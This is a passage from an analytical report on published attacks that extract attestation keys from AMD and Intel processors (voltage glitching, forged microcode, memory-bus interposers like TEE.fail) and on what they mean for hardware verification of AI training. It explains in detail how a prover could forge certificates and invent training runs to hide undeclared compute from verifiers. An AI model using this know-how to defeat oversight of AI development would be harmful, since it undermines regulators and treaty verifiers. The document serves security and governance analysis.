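Six successes are too few to show that one generation is harder to attack than another. The low success rates do little to hinder an attacker, because a failed attempt requires only a restart and the equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. Buhren and colleagues report an average wait of 13.5 minutes on Naples and 46.5 minutes on Milan, though the successes came at irregular intervals. The first success on each processor, before tuning was complete, took less than six hours. The main equipment cost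 less than $50.

The team recovered the secret behind the chip endorsement key on all three processors. Milan also had a newer kind of attestation key, which AMD had designed to limit the damage from stolen keys.

### The version-bound key

The 2019 paper had proposed deriving the endorsement key from both the fused secret and the firmware version, so that a key stolen through old firmware would be useless once customers demanded new firmware. AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP, an extension of SEV that first appeared on Milan, and calls the resulting key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK).

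Buhren and colleagues worked out the derivation from the firmware. It begins with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and applies the hash function SHA-384 repeatedly:

s₂₅₄ = SHA-384(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = SHA-384(s₂₅₄), and so on down to s₀

Firmware with security version v gets its key from the secret s_v, which the boot code computes by hashing the root secret 255 − v times. The chain continues in the same way with the versions of the SEV firmware and the microcode, and the chip turns the final value into a signing key. Old firmware can't compute the secrets of newer versions because reversing the hash is infeasible. Newer firmware can compute the older secrets, which AMD wanted so that a machine could fall back to a lower version.

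If researchers find a flaw in version 3 and AMD releases version 4, an owner can still reinstall version 3 and extract its secret. But that secret produces keys only for version 3 and below, so a verifier that requests the chip's version 4 certificate from AMD's server will reject anything signed with those keys. The VCEK therefore solves the rollback problem of 2019, as long as the root secret remains inside the chip.

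The voltage attack breaks that condition. The chip reads the version from the firmware's header and accepts it because AMD signed the header. Once the chip had accepted their public key, the researchers could sign their own firmware and label it version 255, the highest possible. The chip then gave that firmware secrets from the top of the chain. The team used these to derive the Milan processor's VCEKs for every combination of firmware versions, including versions AMD had not yet released.

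A thief can also use the key far from the chip it came from, since a signature doesn't show which machine produced it. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker in a private laboratory extracts a key from any processor of the right generation and uses it to sign a false report about a program that manages the transfer of virtual machines between servers. A second, untouched server accepts the report and hands over the keys to a customer's memory. Similarly, a prover could extract a key from a spare processor and sign reports about a training run in a data centre where that processor has never been.

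AMD responded that the attack mattered little in practice because it required physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. The researchers disagreed. Extracting keys requires physical access to some AMD processor, which a prover already has, but forging a report about another machine doesn't require access to that machine, as the researchers' second server shows.

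Buhren and colleagues proposed mixing a hash of the firmware into the secret, in place of its version number. The attacker's firmware would then receive a secret that matched no certificate from AMD. Nvidia's H100 derives its attestation key in a similar way. The disadvantage is that every update changes the key, even one unrelated to security, and a machine can no longer fall back to an older version. The paper also suggests adding circuits, common in smartcards, that detect sudden voltage changes. But AMD could add these defenses only to new processors.

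### The same secret behind a second witness

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that stores keys, records which software the machine started and can sign that record. Some TPMs are separate chips, but on many AMD machines the TPM is a program that runs on the Secure Processor, so a verifier cannot use it as an independent check on the Secure Processor's statements.

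In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) adapted the voltage attack to AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 consumer processors. The TPM encrypts its stored data with keys it derives from a secret unique to each processor. The researchers extracted what they needed to compute these keys and could then decrypt everything in the TPM, whatever password or other condition its owner had set. They demonstrated this on a laptop and two desktop processors.

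The equipment cost just under $200. With practice, the team needed two to three hours for a new device. After that, repeating the decryption took about 15 minutes, and the secret remained useful indefinitely because the chip can't change it. On the older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors, an error in the unchangeable boot code would make voltage glitching unnecessary, but someone would first have to work out how those chips store the TPM's data.

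Jacob and colleagues were mainly interested in disk encryption. They found that once an attacker had the TPM's contents, guessing a four-digit PIN for Microsoft's BitLocker would take half a second instead of 3.5 days. But the stolen contents also include any private key in the TPM, which an attacker could use to forge its signatures. A verifier therefore gains little from a second signature if both signatures depend on the same core. A separate TPM chip would be better, since the researchers knew of no attack that had extracted the full contents of one. However, it would attest only to the software that the machine started, not to a protected virtual machine.

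AMD could not fix this with an update, because an attacker who had taken over the Secure Processor's firmware would have access to any new secret the firmware could use. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix no earlier than the next generation of processors.

### Forged microcode

In September 2024, Google told AMD about a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was a design error in the cryptography.

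Before installing an update, a Zen processor computes a short value from it and checks AMD's signature on that value. This is safe only if nobody can construct a second update with the same value. AMD computed the value with CMAC, an algorithm for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key, when it should have used a hash function. Anyone who knows the CMAC key can construct a different message with the same value. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that every Zen processor must contain the same key to check the same updates. Extracting the key from one processor would therefore compromise all the others.

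Google's researchers recognised the key in an old Zen 1 chip as an example key published by NIST, the US standards agency. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. The researchers could then make their own microcode pass as AMD's. *EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025) reports that this works on all AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5 and lets the researchers change what the processor's instructions do. The attack requires administrator privileges but no physical access.

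AMD describes the possible harm as a loss of confidentiality and integrity in a protected virtual machine. An attacker doesn't need to steal the attestation key, because the Secure Processor can sign a correct measurement of the software with its genuine key, and the main cores can then run that software with altered instructions. If the software is a training program that hashes its data and weights, altered instructions could make it record false hashes. Checking the signature, the certificate and the measurement would not expose the alteration.

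AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024. News of the flaw leaked in January 2025, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a download page, and Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors.

The repair replaces CMAC with a secure hash function and updates the Secure Processor, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load a forged update. On processors with SEV-SNP, AMD also raised the firmware version, so a verifier can confirm the repair by checking the attestation report for the new version. A machine that returns to unrepaired firmware can't sign with the VCEK for the repaired version.

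Naples and Rome received new microcode, but they don't support SEV-SNP, so they have no version-bound key to prove that it is installed. On newer machines, reports from before the repair remain doubtful, as they did after Foreshadow. A routine software update also isn't enough to install the repair. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161*, Ubuntu's package contains only the firmware that supports attestation, and the complete repair comes in a BIOS upgrade from the computer's manufacturer.

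### Milan's root secret without a laboratory

Until 2026, extracting the root secret from a Milan processor required work on the motherboard. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it with software alone.

The attack started from a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with almost no detail. Milan's boot code checked the signature on encrypted firmware but did not check the decrypted result. An attacker who changed the decryption key could therefore turn properly signed firmware into something else. In response, AMD stopped shipping encrypted firmware in 2021 and raised the version number. Owners could still reinstall the old firmware and exploit the flaw, but they obtained only the secrets for the lowest version, so the VCEK still worked as intended at this point.

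Shen and Qin then found that AMD had blocked the Secure Processor's firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not from writing to them. They found two ways to use this write access to recover the secret. With the secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version.

In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD calls the first step a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack is impossible on modern firmware. When the researchers reported the fuse problem, AMD replied that no action was necessary because an attacker would first have to exploit the older flaw. That answer is fair for a customer whose cloud company keeps its firmware up to date, but a dishonest owner can install the old firmware, take the root secret, and then forge reports that show the latest firmware version.

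As Asad and colleagues stress, the attack exploited a chain of firmware flaws, not a weakness in how the key is derived. But a sound derivation doesn't protect a verifier once an attacker has the root secret. Using firmware hashes instead of version numbers, as the 2021 paper proposed, would have stopped only one of Shen and Qin's two methods. To stop the other, AMD would have to write-protect the fuses or enable error checks that it had designed for them but left switched off.

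### One chip at a time or a whole fleet

If a verifier checks every processor's certificate, a prover inventing a training run on 1,000 servers with two Milan processors each would need signatures from 2,000 different keys. At the average wait of 46.5 minutes, extracting them would take about 65 days with one set of glitching equipment, or about a week with ten. These estimates leave out the time to connect each motherboard and assume that settings found on one processor work on others of the same model, which Buhren and colleagues did not test. If each processor took six hours, ten sets would need about 50 days. The labour would deter a small company or a lone administrator, but probably not a state that has already bought the servers.

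Exploiting the microcode flaw took hardly any work per chip. All the processors relied on the same key, so a forged update that worked on one could work on others that accepted the same update, and an administrator could distribute it over a network. A prover that uses altered microcode can lie about what its processors did, but it still needs real, running processors to sign its reports. A prover with stolen keys does not, so it can sign for processors that are switched off, destroyed or busy with undeclared work.

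AMD fixed the faulty microcode check with an update, and verifiers can refuse reports from SEV-SNP machines that lack the update. The voltage attack is slow to repeat, but AMD can't remove the weakness from processors it has already sold.

Shen and Qin's attack on Milan has the advantages of both methods. Each chip has its own secret, so a prover has to attack every processor, but it can do so with software and without opening any servers. The attack yields a root secret that no update can replace, so a verifier has strong grounds to refuse evidence that rests only on Milan's signatures. The attack's first step doesn't work on Zen 4 and Zen 5, which also check the firmware after decrypting it, and the published voltage attacks only reach Zen 3. The newer processors are therefore a better basis for evidence, although researchers attacked protected AMD machines again in autumn 2025, through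 the memory bus.

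## 2020 to 2025: Attestation is proposed as evidence about AI training

While some researchers were extracting keys from Intel and AMD processors, others were proposing to use signatures from such keys to check what AI developers do. The first suggestions were modest. In 2020, researchers who wanted AI companies to make claims that outsiders could check recommended building security features into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train large models. Only general-purpose processors had TEEs at the time. The researchers were interested partly in guaranteeing that a model would never leave a particular chip, which would protect a developer against theft but wouldn't show how the developer had trained the model.

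The researchers also proposed that an auditor who knows how much computing power a company has could compare it with the amount the company reports using on a project. A large difference would suggest that the company did something it didn't report. Later proposals took up this idea. The researchers recommended that AI labs begin by measuring their own use in detail.

### What the chips would sign

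In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce rules on large training runs, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises. Firmware on the chip would save a copy of the model's weights from time to time, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer would keep a training transcript, the record of code, data order and saved weights that supposedly produced the model. Inspectors would compare the transcript with the logs of a sample of chips. A matching hash would show that the chip had held those exact weights, and repeating part of the training would show whether the transcript leads to them. The verifier would still have to trust the chip's firmware and key.

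Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Their proposals include having chips sign evidence of their location. Servers around the world would send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies, which sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location by answering from a computer near the server while the chip was in another country.

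*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, proposes that chips sign records of how much work they do. Each chip would generate its own key pair and share the public key before any measurement. Meters on the chip would count clock cycles or other signs of activity, and the chip would sign the readings with its private key. A regulator could use the readings to enforce a reporting threshold such as the 10^26 operations in US Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025. The workshop's participants worried that someone might tamper with the meters, but a prover with the private key could sign false readings without touching them.

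By 2025 companies were building software for attested training records. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loaded first. They also sign a temporary session key, which signs any code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the complete logs can check the signatures against them. But a prover who had extracted the hardware keys could use them to sign its own session key, then use that key to sign records of data that no machine ever loaded.

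Petrie and Aarne's proposal, FlexHEG, adds a separate "guarantee processor" to each accelerator or group of accelerators and puts both inside a protective enclosure. The guarantee processor observes the work, checks it against an agreed rule and signs a certificate that the work complied. The developer can show the certificate without disclosing its code or data. This confidentiality also leaves a forger less to invent, because a certificate of compliance contains almost nothing for a verifier to cross-check, while a false log has to be consistent with itself and with the final model.

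In a paper published in July 2025 by RAND, a US policy research organisation, Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how chips could certify training. The workload certificates they propose depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware and an approved operating system. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be. The approved software compares this declaration with what the chips do. It can either assess the job itself or sign a log that the verifier tests later.

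The software has to identify weights by how the chips use them. Hashing the cluster's final output isn't enough, because a prover could encode forbidden weights in output that looks harmless. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine information from across the cluster to update the weights. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of reliably identifying weights and data that the prover may be disguising. A prover with a stolen key can bypass this check, because no approved software has to examine the job.

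### Making the chip-hours add up

A prover could run a forbidden job and throw away the certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this. A chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the prover can't edit, or slow down unless the verifier confirms that each certificate has arrived. A third option is compute accounting, in which each certificate records how many chip-hours the job took. The verifier separately finds out how many chips the prover has and how long they ran. The prover then has to show certificates for nearly all of those hours, so a missing certificate leaves a gap in the total.

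Scher and Thiergart describe the same check. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre shows that the chips had too few hours left over for a violation.

If the verifier doesn't trust the chips to report their own hours, it can estimate them from the declared work. Baker and colleagues use the formula

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

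where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Take a chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. At 40% utilisation, a declared run of 10^26 operations accounts for about 69 million chip-hours.

The result depends heavily on the utilisation figure. If the prover can run the same job at 50%, it needs only about 56 million hours and has 14 million to spare, enough to perform another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the declared run, without forging anything. Baker and colleagues therefore advise verifiers to assume a high utilisation. They report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job and the hardware, and expect that estimates of the highest achievable figure may remain quite uncertain.

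A prover could also exaggerate by claiming to have run a job more often than it did. It could declare code full of useless calculations and never perform them, or declare inference whose answers it can predict with less computation than running the model would take. Baker and colleagues propose checks for each, such as searching for duplicate jobs and asking for the model's intermediate results. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to catch.

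Small errors matter because even a small share of a large data centre can do a lot of computing. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second. One per cent of them would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days at full speed, or closer to 300 days at 40% utilisation. Ordinary attestation doesn't rule out this kind of undeclared use, because a report covers one virtual machine and the same computer could be running another.

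### A fictitious run as cover

An undeclared run is real computation for which the prover offers no evidence, the reverse of a fictitious run. A verifier detects an undeclared run by finding hours that no declaration explains, and a fictitious run by finding that a declaration is false. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy and completeness of declarations as separate goals. In compute accounting, however, completeness depends on accuracy. The verifier checks completeness by adding up the declared hours, so a false declaration accepted as accurate also makes the total appear complete.

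A cheater has a reason to invent a training run, because it must account for the chip time it used in secret. Suppose a prover has 100,000 chips that the verifier knows about, and spends 90 days using 32,000 of them to train a forbidden model. If it declares only its other work, the verifier finds 69 million chip-hours missing. The prover might say that the chips were idle, but the verifier's electricity meters would show that they were drawing power. With stolen keys, the prover could instead sign certificates for a permitted run on the same chips over the same 90 days. The hours would then add up, and the meter readings would fit the false account because the chips really were busy.

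Detailed power measurements could still reveal a false declaration if the declared job should have produced a different pattern. But the prover can declare a job that resembles the one it really ran. Training a model on forbidden data could draw power in much the same way as training a similar model on permitted data. Outside measurements are more useful against a prover that declares inference and secretly trains.

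A prover that owns chips the verifier doesn't know about can leave their work undeclared without forging any evidence. Baker and colleagues address this by tracking chips from the factory onward. Forged certificates are useful for the chips that the verifier already counts.

A prover may also lie about a run without hiding any hours. It could declare the right model, chips and amount of work, but claim to have used a filtered dataset when the actual dataset contained prohibited biological data. This is also a fictitious run, since the training didn't happen as described. Accounting can't detect it, because every hour did go into training that model.

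### How much work one key certifies

A stolen key can sign any number of reports, describing any amount of work. Accounting does impose a limit, because a verifier who adds up the work won't credit a chip with more than it could have done. For the chip in the earlier example, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the limit is

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips. How many keys a forger needs depends on how many chips share a signer.

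| Who signs | Most that one key can certify in 90 days | Keys needed to invent a run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 3.1 × 10^21 operations | About 32,000 |
| One processor for each eight-GPU server | 2.5 × 10^22 operations | About 4,000 |
| One coordinator for the whole cluster | The whole run | 1 |

The workshop's design belongs in the first row because each device signs its own meter readings. Current servers are closer to the second row, because the CPU signs the statement about the training program. GPUs doing undeclared work could still supply genuine firmware reports, so the prover would need to forge only the CPU's statement.

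The third row could arise from an attempt to solve a different problem. Baker and colleagues worry that a prover might add chips without the approved software to a cluster, where they could exchange data and leave no log. They suggest that the cluster's main CPU list the identities of its chips in the certificate, so that an unauthorised chip would be noticed. But if only the main CPU signs, someone with its key can list 32,000 chips that never worked together. A similar issue arises with FlexHEG, for which Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around anything from a single chip to a whole rack or more. If each enclosure has one signing processor, an attacker has fewer keys to steal when the enclosures are larger.

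At the average pace of the voltage attack on AMD's Milan processors, ten sets of equipment would need about 13 days to extract 4,000 keys and more than three months to extract 32,000. Extracting a coordinator's key would take less than an hour. The attack doesn't work on newer processors, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of signer matters.

Individual signatures also restrict which keys are worth stealing. If the verifier has a list of the prover's chips, the prover needs keys from the chips whose hours it wants to explain. A key from a spare processor in a laboratory doesn't help, even if the prover adds the spare to the list, because the prover then has to explain as many extra hours as the key can certify.

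The number of keys a prover needs depends on the size of the run it wants to hide. To hide a run of 10^24 operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, the prover would need keys from about 320 chips, or 40 servers. A lower limit therefore reduces the number of keys needed for forgery, and it also requires more precise accounting.

A computer can check 32,000 signatures almost instantly, so a verifier has little reason to rely on a coordinator's report of a whole cluster's hours instead of checking each chip's signature. Individual signatures are less useful for verifying claims about training data, because only some of the GPUs in a large run handle the input data. The workshop's participants did not resolve how to verify a dataset under those conditions. If the verifier relies on one machine to report which data the cluster used, anyone with that machine's key can forge the report,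 no matter how many other chips sign for their hours.

### Whether the chips are secure enough

Baker and colleagues describe the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved, and expect that neither the current nor the next generation of AI chips will be robust. One hardware expert told them that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. These modules are dedicated to protecting keys and other secrets, so they should be easier to defend than a fast general-purpose chip. Other experts said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that they resist giving up performance for security.

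Baker and colleagues also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Such a count is weaker evidence than a demonstrated key theft, since it rises when a company looks harder for flaws. Gloria Z argues that complex systems always have bugs and that finding many doesn't show that the whole approach is wrong.

A stronger reason for doubt is that on-chip verification uses the same chip to do the AI work and to check it, so replacing flawed security hardware means replacing expensive AI chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They conclude that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair, though they allow that existing chips might be secure enough. They treat on-chip evidence as one of six largely independent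 kinds of verification, along with network monitoring, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

Scher and Thiergart are also cautious about existing AI chips, which they warn may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. They are more hopeful about verification as a whole, because access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

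Petrie and Aarne want to build verification into hardware, but even they think that TEE-based records are probably not secure against a sophisticated prover with unrestricted physical access. They suggest that the records might be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them. That is plausible if the attack needs a large team, but a company could much more easily hide two or three people with inexpensive equipment.

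Petrie and Aarne have more confidence in purpose-built hardware. A guarantee processor can be small, simple and slow compared with an AI chip, and its designers can publish the design for others to examine. In the version they favour, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the processor, so it doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's own reports. They also suggest deriving the signing key from physical properties of the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure would change those properties and destroy the key.

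Petrie and Aarne found some precedent for this in four devices on sale from IBM and a company called Private Machines, which had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. AI accelerators also produce much more heat than these devices, and an enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker a way in.

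Petrie and Aarne argue that hardware used to check past work can be breakable, as long as tampering with a large number of devices would leave traces that someone would find. Ansari makes a similar case, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on detecting violations of nuclear agreements. Ansari accepts that a state could open a chip and probe or alter its circuits, but considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one.

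The argument works best when a forger needs many keys. In the earlier example, the prover had to forge evidence for 32,000 of its 100,000 chips. If the prover had to open all 32,000, a verifier who examined ten chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with, assuming the examination always detected tampering. If the prover needed only 320 keys, that chance would fall to 3%, and the verifier would have to examine more than 900 chips to raise it to 95%. If a single coordinator signed for the cluster, random checks would be almost useless, and the verifier would have to guard that machine.

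Tamper-evident hardware can deter a prover from opening chips to get their keys, but only if the prover can't get the same keys without opening them. Ansari's claim about cost concerns attacks on the circuits themselves, which require a specialised laboratory. Voltage glitching needed far less, and researchers found cheap physical attacks on newer servers in autumn 2025. Software attacks such as Foreshadow leave nothing on the chip for an inspector to see.

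Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with new built-in circuits would replace older chips at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Adding separate devices to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker might find those devices easier to disconnect.

Gloria Z is optimistic that engineers can fix the security flaws in TEEs by testing them for years, making chip designs more open and sacrificing some performance. She worries more about having to trust the manufacturers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia control the keys that certify their chips, so each could in principle certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist. A government with enough influence over a manufacturer could obtain false evidence this way without extracting any keys, and stronger protection on the chips would not prevent it.

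## Autumn 2025: Cheap memory-bus attacks reach current servers

Whether a company could secretly attack its own chips depends partly on what the attack costs. Published estimates were high for attacks on the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory modules. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded the bus traffic of a computer running SGX. The processor encrypted the data but not the addresses, so they could see which parts of memory an enclave used and infer confidential data from the pattern. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites that work for an equipment cost of around $170,000 and notes that companies with products built on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

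In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on server memory that each needed at most $1,000 of equipment. Chuang and colleagues used one of them to forge attestation reports from current Intel servers with the latest firmware.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

The first version of SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The processor varied the encryption every time it wrote a block, so the same data looked different each time. When Intel brought SGX to servers, it raised the limit to about a terabyte and gave up this variation. Server processors from Intel and AMD now encrypt memory deterministically, in roughly this way:

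C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is a 16-byte block of data, K is a secret key inside the processor, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. T is a value the processor computes from the block's address. Because T doesn't change over time, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext C.

Suppose a program keeps the answer to a question at address 1000, and somebody records the bus each time the program writes it:

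| Write | Data (hidden from the observer) | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| First | YES | 8f2c… |
| Second | NO | 41d7… |
| Third | YES | 8f2c… |

The observer can see that the first and third answers are equal, even though they can't decrypt anything. If they know that the first answer was YES, perhaps because they asked a question with an obvious answer, they know the third was YES too. YES would have a different ciphertext at address 2000, so the observer has to build a separate dictionary for each address.

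A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A random signing key has far too many, so an attacker can't look it up directly. But a program that signs with the key has to compute with it, and while doing so it may write values to memory that come from a short list.

Intel's attestation software signs with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm. For each signature, the program picks a secret random number k and uses it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects one entry from a small table of precomputed values. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertext of the selected entry against the ciphertexts of the whole table, which gave them k piece by piece. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and anyone who knows k can solve for the private key d:

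d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a fixed public number. They therefore needed to observe only one signature, whereas CacheQuote in 2018 had needed thousands to recover part of a key.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the WireTap attack on 30 September 2025. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic passing between them. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, the older of the two generations of server memory now in common use. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

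The key came from SGX's quoting enclave, the program that Foreshadow and SGAxe had attacked through processor flaws. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the machine was in "fully trusted status", so they had not relied on outdated firmware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, recounts that the researchers used the key to forge reports that passed Intel's own verification library. They also used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its users' data in SGX enclaves. The network then gave their machine a secret seed meant only for genuine enclaves.

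The other DDR4 attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and used a device that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. The device alters addresses on their way to memory so two addresses lead to the same physical location. *TEE Anchor* explains that an attacker can use the duplicate address to extract secrets from protected memory. The KU Leuven team had published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes. Shen and Qin note that the new device evades the check for duplicate addresses at startup.

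Battering RAM also benefits from a second cutback in server processors. Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers dropped the original protections against altered memory and the return of old data when they moved TEEs to servers. Without these protections, a processor cannot reliably detect when memory returns the wrong data.

A verifier could have defended against both attacks by rejecting evidence from DDR4 machines. Intel said the attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, and it had since released three newer generations.

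### TEE.fail and Intel's Provisioning Certification Key

That answer held for four weeks, until the WireTap researchers and their colleagues disclosed TEE.fail on 28 October. It was the first such attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues judged that computer hobbyists could build it. According to the Ritual developer's essay, extracting a key takes about 15 minutes.

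| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Intel servers affected | What the researchers extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Third-generation Xeon | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Third-generation Xeon | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | A Provisioning Certification Key, which covers SGX and TDX |

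The newer servers matter for AI because they support Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which suits a training program better than an SGX enclave does. In the designs that combine Intel and Nvidia chips, the TDX report contains the measurement of the training program.

TDX still depends on SGX for its signatures. An Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds the chip's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. The enclave uses the PCK to certify the chip's attestation key, which the quoting enclave uses to sign reports. A verifier follows these signatures from the report back to Intel. SGX and TDX both rely on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, so both fail if an attacker obtains the PCK.

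TEE.fail extracted the PCK, one step above the key that WireTap had extracted from the bottom of this chain. With the PCK, Chuang and colleagues could create their own attestation keys and certify them as if they belonged to a real quoting enclave. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on an ordinary computer without a TEE.

When a verifier checks an Intel report, the result includes a status that shows whether the chip has all current security updates, the best being "UpToDate". Chuang and colleagues took the PCK from a machine with this status, and their forgeries received it too. The Ritual developer's essay describes a forged TDX report that passed at the highest level despite its nonsensical measurements. A cheating prover would instead use the measurement of the approved training program, and would include the verifier's nonce and the hash of an invented training record.

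After Foreshadow, Intel repaired the flaw and issued new keys, so verifiers could tell repaired chips from vulnerable ones. New keys wouldn't make this possible after TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine in current processors, so a chip with a new PCK would have the same engine, and its owner could extract the new key in the same way.

A PCK certificate identifies the chip it belongs to, which limits how much a forger can do with one key. To invent a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days, a prover whose servers each have eight GPUs and one signing processor would need about 4,000 keys. If each key takes 15 minutes to extract, ten sets of equipment would finish in about four days, compared with 13 days for the voltage attack on AMD's Milan. For a run of 10^24 operations, one set would need ten hours. These figures exclude the time to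 install the device in each server, which could well be longer than 15 minutes. Even so, a small team could do this with perhaps $10,000 of equipment.

### Keys inside an AMD virtual machine

Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors. They extracted private signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, but they didn't extract AMD's attestation key or forge an AMD attestation report. The attestation key belongs to the Secure Processor, which has its own memory on the chip, so an observer on the memory bus doesn't see the computation that uses it. Shen and Qin later stole Milan's root secret, which does allow forged AMD reports, but they used firmware flaws rather than an attack on the memory bus.

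The program was OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Its signing code is constant-time, meaning that it runs the same steps in the same time whatever the key. This protects against timing attacks, but the values that the code writes to memory still depend on the key, and deterministic encryption reveals when two of them are equal. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The feature was on during the test but didn't help, because the interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires.

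A prover could use such a theft against some designs for training records. EQTY Lab's approach, for example, depends on a temporary session key. Even if the approved software starts properly on an AMD server and the chip signs a correct report, the software might keep the session key in main memory. The prover could then extract the key and sign entries for data that no machine ever loaded, and the AMD signature at the top of the record would still be genuine. The prover would need a real server to start the approved software each time, and the stolen key would work only for that session. A design in which the Secure Processor signs every entry would avoid this particular theft.

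Intel servers would have the same weakness even if Intel's own signing enclaves were safe. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret, whose nodes all share one master key. They read a node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the quoting enclave or needing the PCK.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own. They did this with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. A service for running code notebooks and a front end for a language model both passed attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

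An Nvidia report proves that a genuine GPU with approved firmware signed the verifier's nonce. It doesn't identify the computer that contains the GPU. On an honest machine, software in the protected virtual machine links the GPU to the computer. According to *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting generative models with TDX and the H100, that software has to obtain the GPU's attestation and confirm that the GPU is in the expected state. Asad and Grunseid add that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the CPU only after these checks succeed. The verifier doesn't observe any of this and relies on the CPU's report to show that the right software was running.

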